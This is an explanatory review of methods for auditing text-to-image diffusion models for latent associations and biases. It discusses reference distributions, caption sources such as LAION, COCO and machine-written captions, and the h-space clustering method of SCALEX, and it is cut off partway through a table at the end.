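# Finding hidden biases in text-to-image models from naturally occurring captions

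## What is a latent association, and when does it count as bias?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include OpenAI's DALL·E series, FLUX from Black Forest Labs, and Stable Diffusion, which researchers often study because anyone can download it. These models learn from huge collections of images paired with text, mostly from the web. A model learns what a train looks like, but it also learns what tends to accompany trains in those images, so it may regularly produce yellow trains when the prompt mentions no colour.

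When a model regularly adds something the caption doesn't mention, that addition is an association, which is a description of what the model does. A bias is a gap between what the model does and some standard, so its size depends on the standard. Audits of these models often call an association a bias without making this distinction.

### From a caption to an image

Most of the models that researchers have audited are diffusion models. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion. Training starts with a captioned image, which an encoder compresses to save computation. The training program adds a known amount of random noise, and a neural network has to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. In symbols:

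x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as the step number t rises, until almost nothing of the image remains. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. When little of the image remains, a good prediction has to rely on the caption and on what training images with similar captions looked like, which is how the model picks up associations.

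A separate model, the text encoder, turns the caption into lists of numbers. Cross-attention layers then let each region of the image draw on those numbers. The text encoder has usually already been trained on web data, and Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* that it can therefore add its own skew. For example, if it places "doctor" close to "man", the image leans male before denoising begins.

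The denoising network in older models is a U-Net, which compresses the image into a small middle layer and then expands it again. Researchers can use the activations of that middle layer, known as h-space, to map the model's concepts. Newer models mostly use transformers, the architecture behind language models.

To make a new image, the model runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The network predicts the noise and the program removes some of it, repeating these steps often a few dozen times. A decoder then turns the result into a full-size picture. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the model returns the same image whenever the seed, prompt and settings are the same, and a different one if the seed changes.

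The starting noise matters more than one might expect. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) notes that a single prediction from it already shows the rough layout, the dominant colours and the placement of objects. Other details settle later. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 partway through. By step 6 of 28 it could answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint nearly as well as it ever would. Its answers about textures, clothing and hair improved a good deal in later steps. (Poor answers at step 6 could also mean that the information was there and the language model failed to read it.)

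The last setting is guidance strength. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed making two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference between them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 1 nothing changes. Higher values give images that fit the prompt better but vary less. In an idealised reading, the model draws an image x with probability proportional to p(x) · p(prompt | x)^w, so raising w can strengthen an association. Suppose yellow vehicles and vehicles of other colours are equally common, and a yellow one is four times as likely to carry the caption "train". At w = 1, 80% of the generated trains are yellow. At w = 2 the ratio of yellow trains to others is 16 to 1, or 94% yellow, and at w = 3 it is 64 to 1, or 98%.

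Real models do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but guidance strength does affect their results. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated faces for 33 occupations with FLUX.2 at five guidance strengths between 1 and 5. Within an occupation, the share of women differed by 15.9 percentage points on average between the highest and the lowest of the five. An audit at one guidance strength therefore measures bias only at that strength.

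### What the prompt leaves out

No prompt of reasonable length describes a whole picture. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, give examples of what prompts leave out. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife but doesn't specify which kind. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" doesn't specify the food or the animal, and what counts as breakfast or a pet varies by country. "A boss addressing workers" gives no gender, because English does not require one. Although text can omit these details, a photorealistic image of a boss has to show a particular person, and Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to fall back on correlations in its training data.

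Many of these additions are harmless. In Yamamoto and colleagues' data, one image for the prompt "capital letter a" showed a dark green letter. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives examples closer to a stereotype, such as "a doctor" consistently producing a man in a white coat, or "a wedding cake" a tall, tiered, white one, which it says may happen. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) mention in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* that "USA President" repeatedly produces images of Donald Trump.

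Zaleska and colleagues also looked for where Stable Diffusion 1.5 determines such details. They generated images from open prompts like "a photo of a person", labelled the results, and trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from activations inside the model. The classifiers were more accurate just after the self-attention layers, where regions of the image exchange information with one another, than after the cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the text. Adjusting a few of those self-attention layers cut the distance between the model's gender split and the target split from 0.564 to 0.087. So the model fills in such details partly outside the text encoder, and a less biased text encoder would probably not stop all of it.

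An association is a regular link between something in the prompt and something the model adds unasked. A single green letter isn't enough to show one, since another seed might give a red letter, but nine green letters in ten over many seeds would be. The link also has to be specific to the prompt. Daylight that appears in nearly every image, whatever the prompt, is a general default of the model and tells us little about trains. These associations are latent because they show up in counts over many images or in the model's activations, but not in the prompt or any single image.

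Counting by hand is slow, so researchers use other models to do it.

- **CLIP** learned from 400 million image-text pairs to score how well an image and a text match, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. If "a photo of a woman" scores higher than "a photo of a man", the higher score serves as the label, with no extra training for that task.
- **A visual question answering (VQA) model** takes an image and a written question, such as "What colour is the train?", and returns a short answer. It suits properties for which nobody has built a classifier.
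- **An object detector** draws boxes around the objects in an image and names them. Kim and colleagues used one called YOLO to find the person in each picture before CLIP labelled the gender.

All three make mistakes, and some of the mistakes are themselves skewed.

### Bias against what?

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as the share of generated images with some attribute minus the share in a reference distribution. Researchers can measure the generated share, but they have to choose the reference, which is usually equal shares for every group, real-world statistics, or the training data.

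In a hypothetical example, a model produces 100 images of a profession, and 20 of them show women. Women hold 15% of the jobs in that profession and appear in 20% of the matching training images.

| Reference | Expected share of women | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −30 points | Too few women |
| Workforce statistics | 15% | +5 points | Too many women |
| Training data | 20% | 0 points | No bias |

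The images are the same in every row.

A hundred images is also a small sample. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a cautious formula for the margin of error. Here it gives about 14 points either way at 95% confidence, compared with about 8 from the usual textbook approximation. By either margin, the 30-point gap is real, but the 5-point gap could be chance. With 1,000 images, the cautious margin falls to about 4 points, which a 5-point gap would just exceed. Rahman and colleagues fix the reference and a tolerance in advance, so an audit can also be inconclusive.

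Each reference answers a different question. Equal shares suit someone who wants users to see men and women equally often, whatever the labour market looks like. Comparing the images with workforce statistics shows whether they match the world, but a model can pass by reproducing an inequality that many people would like to end. Comparing them with the training data shows whether the model added a skew (bias amplification), but a model that faithfully copies badly skewed data will show no amplification. The subtraction measures only the disparity, which Smith and colleagues call bias. They complain that the field confuses it with fairness, the judgement about what the shares ought to be.

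The phrase "real-world statistics" also doesn't specify which part of the world. *BAFIS* (2026) compared newer models with German employment figures and found that they did not exaggerate existing gender gaps, whereas earlier work had found that models did exaggerate them relative to US figures. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the models showed a lower share of men than the German workforce has. Both the models and the country changed between the comparisons, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the different result.

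Many associations have no good reference to compare against. Disability surveys could show how many disabled people use wheelchairs, but it is harder to say what share of trains should be yellow, and equal shares for every colour would be a strange ideal. Until someone names a reference, the link between trains and yellow is an association, not a bias.

### Targeted probing and open exploration

Targeted probing tests for a bias that the researcher chose beforehand. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example. It examined images that Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 generated from the prompt "Photo portrait of a [occupation]", using 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

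Luccioni and colleagues did not want to assign a gender or ethnicity to people who do not exist, so they compared images of occupations with a reference set of portraits. They combined 4 gender phrases with 17 ethnicity phrases into 68 prompts and generated 2,040 portraits. A VQA model turned each portrait into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the portraits into 24 groups by similarity. The researchers then checked which group each occupation image resembled most. For 40.1% of the occupation images, it was a single group made up largely of portraits from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender.

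For the comparison with labour statistics, the occupations were ranked by the share of their US workers who are women, then divided into fifths. The model columns below give the percentage of images that fell into groups in which "woman" was prominent among the prompts.

| Occupations, by women's share of jobs | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
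| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Compared with the workforce, Stable Diffusion 1.4's percentages are close at both ends and about 15 points too low in the middle. Compared with equal shares, however, its 83.0% in the highest fifth is 33 points too high. The percentages are not exactly shares of women, because some of the groups also contain portraits of non-binary people, so the small gaps are less reliable than the large ones. The DALL·E 2 results need further caution because it was a deployed generator, a product that may rewrite prompts and filter images around the model, and Luccioni and colleagues could not see what it did to their prompts and images.

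A targeted test can also contradict the stereotype behind it. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapted eight association tests from psychology to Stable Diffusion 2.1. In one test, images for career prompts were clearly more similar to images of men than images for family prompts were. The link between science and men was too weak to distinguish from chance, and images of dark skin were closer to the "pleasant" images than those of light skin were, the reverse of the usual result in people. Targeted probing remains common. *BiasIG* (2026), for example, compares eight models on a fixed set of social biases.

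An audit based on a fixed list misses any association its compiler did not think of. An audit of gender by occupation will never detect an association between trains and the colour yellow, however many images it generates, and portrait prompts show little of the streets, rooms and objects where other associations might appear. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues found associations that their gender and ethnicity scores did not measure. Their tools for browsing images by colour and visual similarity turned up stereotypical Native American headdresses, firefighters in red and nurses in blue scrubs.

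Open exploration starts without a list of associations to test. A researcher generates images from a wide range of prompts, or records the model's activations, and looks for whatever recurs. *MineTheGap* (2025) is one of several attempts to automate this search. Each finding is weaker evidence than a result from a targeted test, where the researcher chooses the hypothesis, and usually the reference, before generating any images. If a researcher checks 1,000 possible associations at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear significant by chance even if the model has none of them, so the findings need to be tested again on new images.

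The search also depends on its prompts, because it can only find associations with things the prompts describe. Ordinary captions are appealing prompts because people wrote them to describe pictures, with no particular bias in mind.

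## Which captions are used, and how does the choice shape the result?

Researchers use "caption" for texts with very different origins. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025), for example, proposes mapping a model's concepts with "a dataset of naturally occurring captions". Such a dataset could contain text from web pages, sentences that annotators wrote for a benchmark, prompts that people typed into an image generator, or descriptions that another AI model wrote. These texts differ in subject, length and tone, so two audits of the same model can find different associations only because they used different captions.

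### Where the captions come from

Stable Diffusion learned from alt text, the description that a web page stores for an image in case the image fails to load or a visitor uses a screen reader. Its developers trained it on parts of the collection described in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), which comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Schuhmann and colleagues started with about 50 billion images, used CLIP to score how well each one matched its alt text, and threw out the worst-matching 90%. That left 5.85 billion pairs, of which about 2.32 billion have English text, 2.26 billion have text in other languages, and 1.27 billion have text whose language the software could not identify, such as product names.

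Much alt text barely describes the image. LAION-5B, for example, includes the captions "Green Apple Chair" and "sun snow dog". *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) shows a picture of a quilt with an iron on it whose alt text reads "is he finished...just about!". Other captions read like those of stock photos. For *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) searched LAION for captions that mention occupations and found examples like "Young male nurse wearing surgical antiviral mask". On average, 59.5% of the captions for an occupation stated the person's gender, often because that gender was unusual for the job.

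Benchmark captions are more uniform because annotators wrote them specifically for the datasets. The best known come from COCO, which Schuhmann and colleagues list at 330,000 examples. A typical COCO caption is one plain sentence about what is visible, like "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". Flickr30k has similar sentences for roughly 30,000 photographs from Flickr. Food-500 Cap covers only food, so an audit that uses it can find associations with dishes and tableware but not with occupations.

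A model may not have seen any of these captions in training. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), for instance, uses COCO to evaluate Stable Diffusion 3. If COCO captions bring out an association, the audit shows how the model responds to such captions, but not where it learned the association. Auditors may also filter the COCO captions first, which changes the set again.

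People write differently when they want a picture than when they are describing one. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.8 million different prompts and 14 million images from the public chat server where people tried out the first version of Stable Diffusion. The most common prompts were about 6 to 12 tokens long (words or pieces of words), although many exceeded the model's limit of 75. Of all the prompts, 98.3% were in English. One reads "a keeshond puppy, watercolor painting by jean-baptiste monge, muted colors". Many specify an artistic style, often with stock phrases such as "highly detailed" or the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski.

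*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes a smaller collection from a web app that recorded which images users preferred. It began with about 35,000 different prompts, and the second version has 58,960, according to *FestDPO* (2026). Both collections show what some early enthusiasts wanted to see, which may differ from what a teacher or an advertising agency asks for today.

User prompts also contain stereotypes. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) analyzed all 1.8 million DiffusionDB prompts and found, besides the result in its title, signs of a demand for stereotypical pictures of men and women. When a prompt spells out a stereotype and the image shows it, that is not an association in the sense used here, because the user asked for it.

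Finally, a vision-language model, which takes an image and writes text about it, can produce captions in almost any quantity. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *GPIC*, used one to caption 100 million training images from Flickr and Wikimedia. They decided in advance that 45% of the captions would be short, 45% medium, 9% long and 1% lists of keywords. One short caption, "A bird perches on a bare tree branch against a cloudy sky", could have been written by a COCO annotator. A long caption of a house fills a paragraph and includes details as small as the trash can near the bushes.

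### How the mix of captions sets the total

The simplest thing an open exploration can report is how often a concept appears across all the images. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, whose case studies include an audit of Pick-a-Pic, define this figure as a weighted average over prompts. For a fixed list of captions it is

p(concept) = Σ p(concept | caption) × p(caption)

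where the sum runs over all the captions. The term p(concept | caption) is the share of images showing the concept when the model works from that caption, so it describes the model. The weight p(caption) is the caption's share of the list, and it depends entirely on who compiled the list.

Suppose a model draws women in 90% of its nurse images and 10% of its engineer images, and the list contains only these two occupations.

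| Nurse captions | Engineer captions | Calculation | Women in all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% | 26% |

The model is the same, but one audit would report too many women and another too few. The even split is arguably the worst of the three because it gives exactly 50%, so the model would pass a test for equal shares despite being 40 points away from them in both occupations. An overall figure therefore means little without the figures for each occupation. If an audit publishes those, anyone can recalculate the total for a different mix without generating new images, as long as the new mix contains the same kinds of caption.

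Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues generate the same number of images for every prompt they sample, so each counts equally. DiffusionDB averages nearly eight images per distinct prompt, because people reran prompts with new seeds and settings. Counting each distinct prompt once shows the range of what people asked for. Weighting prompts by their number of images comes closer to what people saw, but gives more influence to users who reran their prompts most often.

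The wording of the captions affects the result, as does the mix of subjects. Seshadri and colleagues' figure of 59.5% suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose 60% of the engineer captions state a gender, half of these use the word "woman", and the model always follows the caption. For the other 40%, the model draws women 10% of the time, as before. Women then appear in 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% of the engineer images. The audit would report a fairly mild skew, even though the model still draws women only 10% of the time when the caption doesn't state a gender. To find associations, researchers have to separate the captions that state an attribute from those that leave it open.

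Maps of a model's activations have the same weakness. Zeng, Chen and Wong group captions by their position in h-space, and suggest that the resulting clusters show which concepts are more important to the model. But a cluster can form only if the list has enough captions about a concept. A list of food captions will tend to produce clusters of dishes, whatever other concepts the model has learned, and a list with three captions about wheelchair users will probably produce no cluster for them. The clusters depend on both the caption list and the model, and researchers can't separate the two effects with a single list.

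### When a model writes the training captions

The obvious solution would be to use the captions the model was trained on, in the same proportions as in training. For early versions of Stable Diffusion, those captions are LAION's alt text. Newer models have mostly been trained on text generated by another model.

Betker and colleagues, who worked on DALL·E 3 at OpenAI, explain the change. People who caption images tend to name the main subject and leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen or the number, colour and position of objects. Alt text is also often wrong. They therefore trained a captioning model and ran it on every image in their dataset. They show the following texts for one photograph of a bathtub.

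| Caption | Text |
|---|---|
| Alt text | "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" |
| Short machine caption | "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor" |
| Long machine caption (opening words) | "this luxurious bathroom features a modern freestanding bathtub in a crisp white finish" |

The long caption contains an opinion as well as extra detail. If the captioning model regularly calls bathrooms like this one luxurious, an image model can learn to associate luxury with freestanding bathtubs, even if that association never appeared on any web page. Betker and colleagues warned that a captioner may have habits that are hard to detect and that "will become biases" of the image model. They meant habits of style, such as capital letters, full stops, caption length and starting every caption with "a". Any other habit should become a bias in the same way, including how the captioner describes people.

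The researchers kept a few original captions to counteract this. Models trained on higher shares of machine-written captions scored better on matching images to prompts, and the model trained on a 65% share scored so badly that the researchers abandoned it halfway through the experiment. DALL·E 3, released in 2023, was trained on 95% machine-written and 5% original captions.

In 2024, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 chose an equal mix of original and machine-written captions. They worried that a model trained only on machine-written captions would lose the ability to depict concepts that the captioning model could not recognise. In their comparison, a model trained on the mix scored 49.78% overall on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and numbers, while one trained only on original captions scored 43.27%.

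Since then, developers have come to design captions much as they design other parts of the model. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes captions as "an engineered interface". The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team, at one stage of training, divided its data into images with their original web text, images with machine-written captions, and images with captions that combined the two. The team kept the web text because it helps the model with short prompts and contains names, such as those of plants and cartoon characters, that a captioner may not recognise. The team also filtered out captions like "Sorry, I cannot provide a caption for this image."

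The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate kinds of caption for general images, text-heavy images, and diagrams. A fourth kind, the "knowledge caption", adds background information not visible in the picture.

What a captioner mentions depends partly on its instructions. *Lens* (2026) told its captioner to include world knowledge, such as the names of celebrities, landmarks and popular dishes. *Pristine Models* (2026) asked for captions of about forty words that describe only what is clearly visible, although its captioner also received a label for the main subject. Under the *Lens* instruction, the caption for a photograph of a famous actor would probably include the actor's name. Without that instruction, a captioner might write "a man in a dark suit", and the image model would learn to connect the same face with the word "man".

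Captioners also make mistakes. Chandrasegaran and colleagues had a language model grade their chosen captioner's captions on a scale from 0 to 2. The captioner scored 1.55 for attaching attributes such as colours to the right objects, the best of the four captioning models they compared. Random mistakes of this kind would mostly weaken an association, but systematic ones could create an association that isn't in the images.

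Developers also shape p(caption) in the training data when they decide how often the model sees each kind of image. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an open model at Princeton University using only long machine-written captions. One set of Flickr photographs made up 98 million of the 168 million images (58%) in their initial collection. In the final training recipe, they gave each of 11 datasets equal weight, which reduced the Flickr set's share to about 9%.

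A recent model may have no natural caption distribution to recover, because its developers have chosen both the wording and the frequencies of its training captions. A researcher can still use COCO captions or alt text as prompts, but these may be quite unlike anything in the model's training data.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues measured how much a mismatch in length alone can matter. They trained models on different mixtures of long and short machine-written captions, then tested them on GenEval's short prompts, both unchanged and after a language model expanded them into paragraphs. The table gives some of the scores, where 1 is perfect.

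| Share of long captions in training | Original short prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The model trained only on long captions failed at most of the short prompts. Repeating each short prompt 12 times added no information but raised the model's score from 0.17 to 0.49, so much of the problem was length. These scores measure whether an image matches its prompt, not which associations it contains, but they are still a reason for caution about audits that give short captions to such a model. An odd result might come from the unfamiliar format, in which case it would be weak evidence of how the model behaves with the prompts it was built for.

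Expanding the captions before generating images makes their format more familiar to the image model, but it also adds content. Betker and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand the prompt "A bird scaring a scarecrow" into one that describes a large, vibrant bird, a sunlit field, and a scarecrow with tattered clothing and a straw hat. If every image then shows a straw hat, the image model is following a detail that GPT-4 added. Auditors who expand captions need to keep both versions so they can distinguish what the language model added from what the image model added.

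### Who can still read the training captions

Researchers need access to the training captions to check whether an association came from them. They could search the LAION-5B dataset freely until 19 December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit organisation that published the dataset, withdrew it the same day.

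LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researcher, though many of these were probably dead already. As a precaution, it also removed about 65 million entries from one edition and 176 million from a stricter one. Researchers must give their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading either edition.

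For most questions about Stable Diffusion's training text, a loss of 1% to 3% hardly matters. But the missing entries are not a random sample, because LAION's filters targeted sexual content. A study of how web captions sexualise women, for example, would lack some of the most relevant evidence. Missing images are a bigger problem. LAION has only ever distributed links to images, and links go dead over time. The caption remains readable after the image disappears, but nobody can check whether the engineer it mentions was a man or a woman.

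Commercial developers usually disclose much less. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the training pairs as coming from "a combination of publicly available and licensed sources". Zeng, Luo and colleagues complain that companies usually keep the training data private even when they let anyone download the model, as Alibaba does with Qwen-Image. Some developers publish their captioning instructions. An outsider can use these to write similar captions for other images, but not to count how often the training captions paired nurses with women.

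A few research projects are fully open. GPIC includes images as well as captions, which avoids dead links, and Zeng, Luo and colleagues released their model, code and data pipeline. Researchers can use such resources to trace an association from a machine-written caption to a generated image, but not to find out what is in the captions used to train DALL·E 3 or Qwen-Image.

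## How can captions map associations inside the model?

*Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) proposed comparing captions by the activations they produce inside the model, so that a researcher with thousands of captions doesn't have to look at thousands of images. If two captions lead to similar activations, the model presumably treats them as similar, and groups of such captions might show how it organises what it has learned. SCALEX is a later, extended version of the method.

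### Why the middle layer?

Kwon et al. introduced h-space in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. They found that adding a fixed set of numbers to the middle layer's activations could change one meaningful feature of an image, such as whether a face smiles. The same addition had the same effect on different images, and a larger addition had a larger effect. Additions worked throughout denoising and did little damage to the picture.

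Kwon et al. showed this on models that each generated one kind of image, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. Stable Diffusion can generate almost anything, so the properties may not all carry over. Their result also concerns changes to the activations, not the raw activations, which can vary for many reasons unrelated to the caption. And h-space doesn't contain all the information about an image, because a U-Net has connections that carry fine detail around the middle layer.

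### From captions to groups

The method has six steps:

1. A caption goes into Stable Diffusion 1.5, along with starting noise from a fixed seed.
2. The program records the output of the middle layer, which has 1,280 values at each position of an 8-by-8 grid. Together these make a list of 81,920 numbers, the caption's vector.
3. The program does the same for every other caption, always with the same seed.
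4. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups captions whose vectors lie close together.
5. A visualisation method called t-SNE draws the captions as dots on a two-dimensional map.
6. A language model reads the captions in each group and names what they have in common.

Recording the activations is difficult because an ordinary diffusion model uses its middle layer at every denoising step, and Zeng and colleagues found the raw activations noisy and dependent on the step. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports a better result for artists' styles, which formed separate groups in h-space at all four noise levels it examined. However, a style affects the whole picture, so it may be easier to detect than the shape of a plate.

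Zeng and colleagues got around the problem with a latent consistency model, a diffusion model with extra training that lets it estimate the finished picture directly from any noisy stage. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the extra training comes as a small add-on file. Such a model usually takes two to six steps to sharpen the image, but they keep only the activations from the first. This takes about 1.1 seconds per caption on one graphics card, so 500,000 captions would take a little over six days.

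The resulting map describes the modified model, but Zeng and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the extra training teaches the model to reproduce the original's final images. They also added the difference between the modified model's male and female vectors to the activations of ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the images changed as expected. This supports their argument in the case of gender, but they show only example images, and plate shapes or soups could behave differently.

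The starting noise also shapes the picture, so two captions with different seeds would have different vectors even if they meant the same thing. When Zeng and colleagues compare particular prompts, they subtract vectors that share a seed, then average the differences over several seeds. But the food map uses vectors from only one seed. Making a second map from a new seed would be an easy way to check which groups are stable.

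HDBSCAN groups points in regions where many lie close together and leaves isolated points ungrouped. It doesn't require the number of groups in advance, but the user must choose the minimum number of points in a group. Changing this minimum can merge, split or remove groups.

### Square plates, soups and phone cases

The first large map used 24,700 captions from Food-500 Cap. Many of its groups were dishes, such as pies, salads, stir-fried noodles, and sandwiches and bread. Less predictable groups included one for purple vegetables, especially purple cabbage, and one for takeaway boxes. Zeng and colleagues were most surprised by a group whose captions had only a square plate in common, and a separate group for rectangular plates. They concluded that the model weights geometry heavily, perhaps more than ingredients.

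The plate groups may simply reflect the layout of the images. The vector keeps the activations for each position on the 8-by-8 grid in order, so it records where things are as well as what they are. Because every caption uses the same seed, two square plates may well occupy the same part of the grid. Plate shape could then dominate the distances between vectors even if it has little other importance in the model. Averaging over the 64 positions before clustering would remove most of the layout information and show whether the plate groups remain.

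A second map showed only soups. Chicken soup and chicken noodle soup overlapped heavily, while cream of mushroom and cream of broccoli were clearly separated. Asian soups tended to be towards the top of the map and Western soups towards the bottom, which Zeng and colleagues took as a hint that the model represents culture.

The SCALEX paper also maps 500,000 random captions from LAION. The groups it points out include weddings, bathrooms, basketball, rings, boots, phone cases, patterned fabric, wall stickers, posters and group photos. These resemble the contents of web shops and photo pages, where much of LAION's text comes from. The map gives a useful overview of the captions' topics, but none of these groups is an association.

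The plate groups aren't yet evidence of associations either. If every caption in a group says "square plate", the model hasn't added anything unrequested, and the group shows only that it distinguishes square plates from round ones, as any good image model should. It would be more interesting if the group also included captions that never mention a plate. If most sushi captions were among them, the model might be adding square plates to sushi.

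The naming step makes such cases easy to miss. Zeng and colleagues introduce SCALEX with the example of chopsticks that consistently appear with Chinese food. If a model does this, the chopsticks may well affect the vectors, but the language model that names the groups receives only the captions. If no caption mentions chopsticks, the name is unlikely to include them. Using captions saves people from interpreting each group by eye, but it also hides the kind of addition that an audit is meant to find.

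### Putting a group back into the model

Zeng and colleagues checked some of the food groups by reversing the process. They averaged the vectors in a group and added the average to the middle layer while the model generated "a photo of food" from seed 0. Adding the square-plate average produced food on a square plate. The bread and pot averages produced bread and a pot, and adding the square-plate and pot averages together produced a square pot. Subtracting the square-plate average removed the square plate and left other features in place.

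This check is better evidence than a map alone because it shows that the vectors contain information the model can use to generate images. If HDBSCAN had grouped the captions by something incidental, such as punctuation, adding their average vector would probably not have produced a square pot. But the published evidence consists of example images, so it doesn't show how often the method works. The check also cannot reveal an association, because the average vector comes from captions about square plates and adding it is an indirect way of asking for a square plate.

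### Testing the distances on gender

Gender offers a stricter test, because researchers can compare distances in h-space with a count of images. Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten prompts for each of ten professions, such as "A pilot sitting in the cockpit, preparing for takeoff." They made a female and a male version of each and calculated

Δ = d(female, neutral) − d(male, neutral)

Here d is the cosine distance between two vectors, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A positive Δ means the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. The researchers then generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to estimate the share of women in them. CLIP agreed with hand labels on 96% of 1,800 images.

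| Profession | Women, SD 1.5 (%) | Δ, SD 1.5 | Women, SDXL (%) | Δ, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58.3 | −0.0003 | 60.0 | 0.0107 |
| Scientist | 41.7 | 0.0088 | 33.3 | 0.0172 |
| Chef | 11.7 | 0.0138 | 3.3 | 0.0185 |
| Lawyer | 25.0 | 0.0145 | 10.0 | 0.0398 |
| Farmer | 23.3 | 0.0153 | 10.0 | 0.0472 |
| Doctor | 45.0 | 0.0170 | 23.3 | 0.0371 |
| Police officer | 10.0 | 0.0295 | 6.7 | 0.0616 |
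| Engineer | 1.7 | 0.0394 | 6.7 | 0.0428 |
| Construction worker | 1.7 | 0.0428 | 0.0 | 0.0736 |
| Pilot | 1.7 | 0.0470 | 0.0 | 0.0917 |

In both Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) and SDXL, a larger, later model in the same family, professions with a larger Δ tend to have fewer women in the images. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the professions, is about −0.83 for SD 1.5 and −0.78 for SDXL. This is a strong relationship for ten professions, and it suggests that h-space reflects the gender the model is likely to draw.

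Δ doesn't match the gender split in the images closely enough to replace counting. In SD 1.5, chef has the third-smallest Δ, but only 11.7% of its images show women. Doctor has a slightly larger Δ, but 45% of its images show women. An auditor using only Δ would therefore have ranked chefs as more balanced than doctors. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The SD 1.5 percentages are all multiples of one sixtieth, so each probably comes from 60 images, which gives the doctor figure a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

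Comparing Δ between models is even riskier. Zeng and colleagues interpret SDXL's larger values as a sign of stronger gender bias. The images partly support this, since women appear in 15% of SDXL's images on average, which is further from an equal share than SD 1.5's 22%. But for teachers and engineers, SDXL has a larger Δ and also shows more women than SD 1.5. SDXL's middle layer also produces 16 times as many numbers, so there is little reason to expect the two models' distances to be on the same scale.

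The test also covers a narrow range of professions. Teacher was the only one whose images showed mostly women, and the list has no jobs like nurse, where one would expect nearly all the images to show women. So we can't tell whether Δ would work as well for professions that skew toward women.

Four of the 100 published "neutral" prompts contain gendered pronouns. They describe a teacher with "her students", a lawyer at "his desk", and two scientists presenting "his findings" and "her research findings". The earlier paper used ChatGPT to describe men and women and then deleted the words that gave the gender, so a few pronouns may have been missed. The effect is probably small. If each prompt produced six images and the model always followed the pronoun, dropping the teacher prompt would lower the share of women among teachers from 58% to 54%, and dropping the lawyer prompt would raise the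 share among lawyers from 25% to 28%.

SCALEX also tests whether Δ depends on how a prompt expresses gender. Zeng and colleagues compared the results for "female doctor" and "male doctor" with those for five other wordings. The table gives the correlation across professions, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Other wording | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
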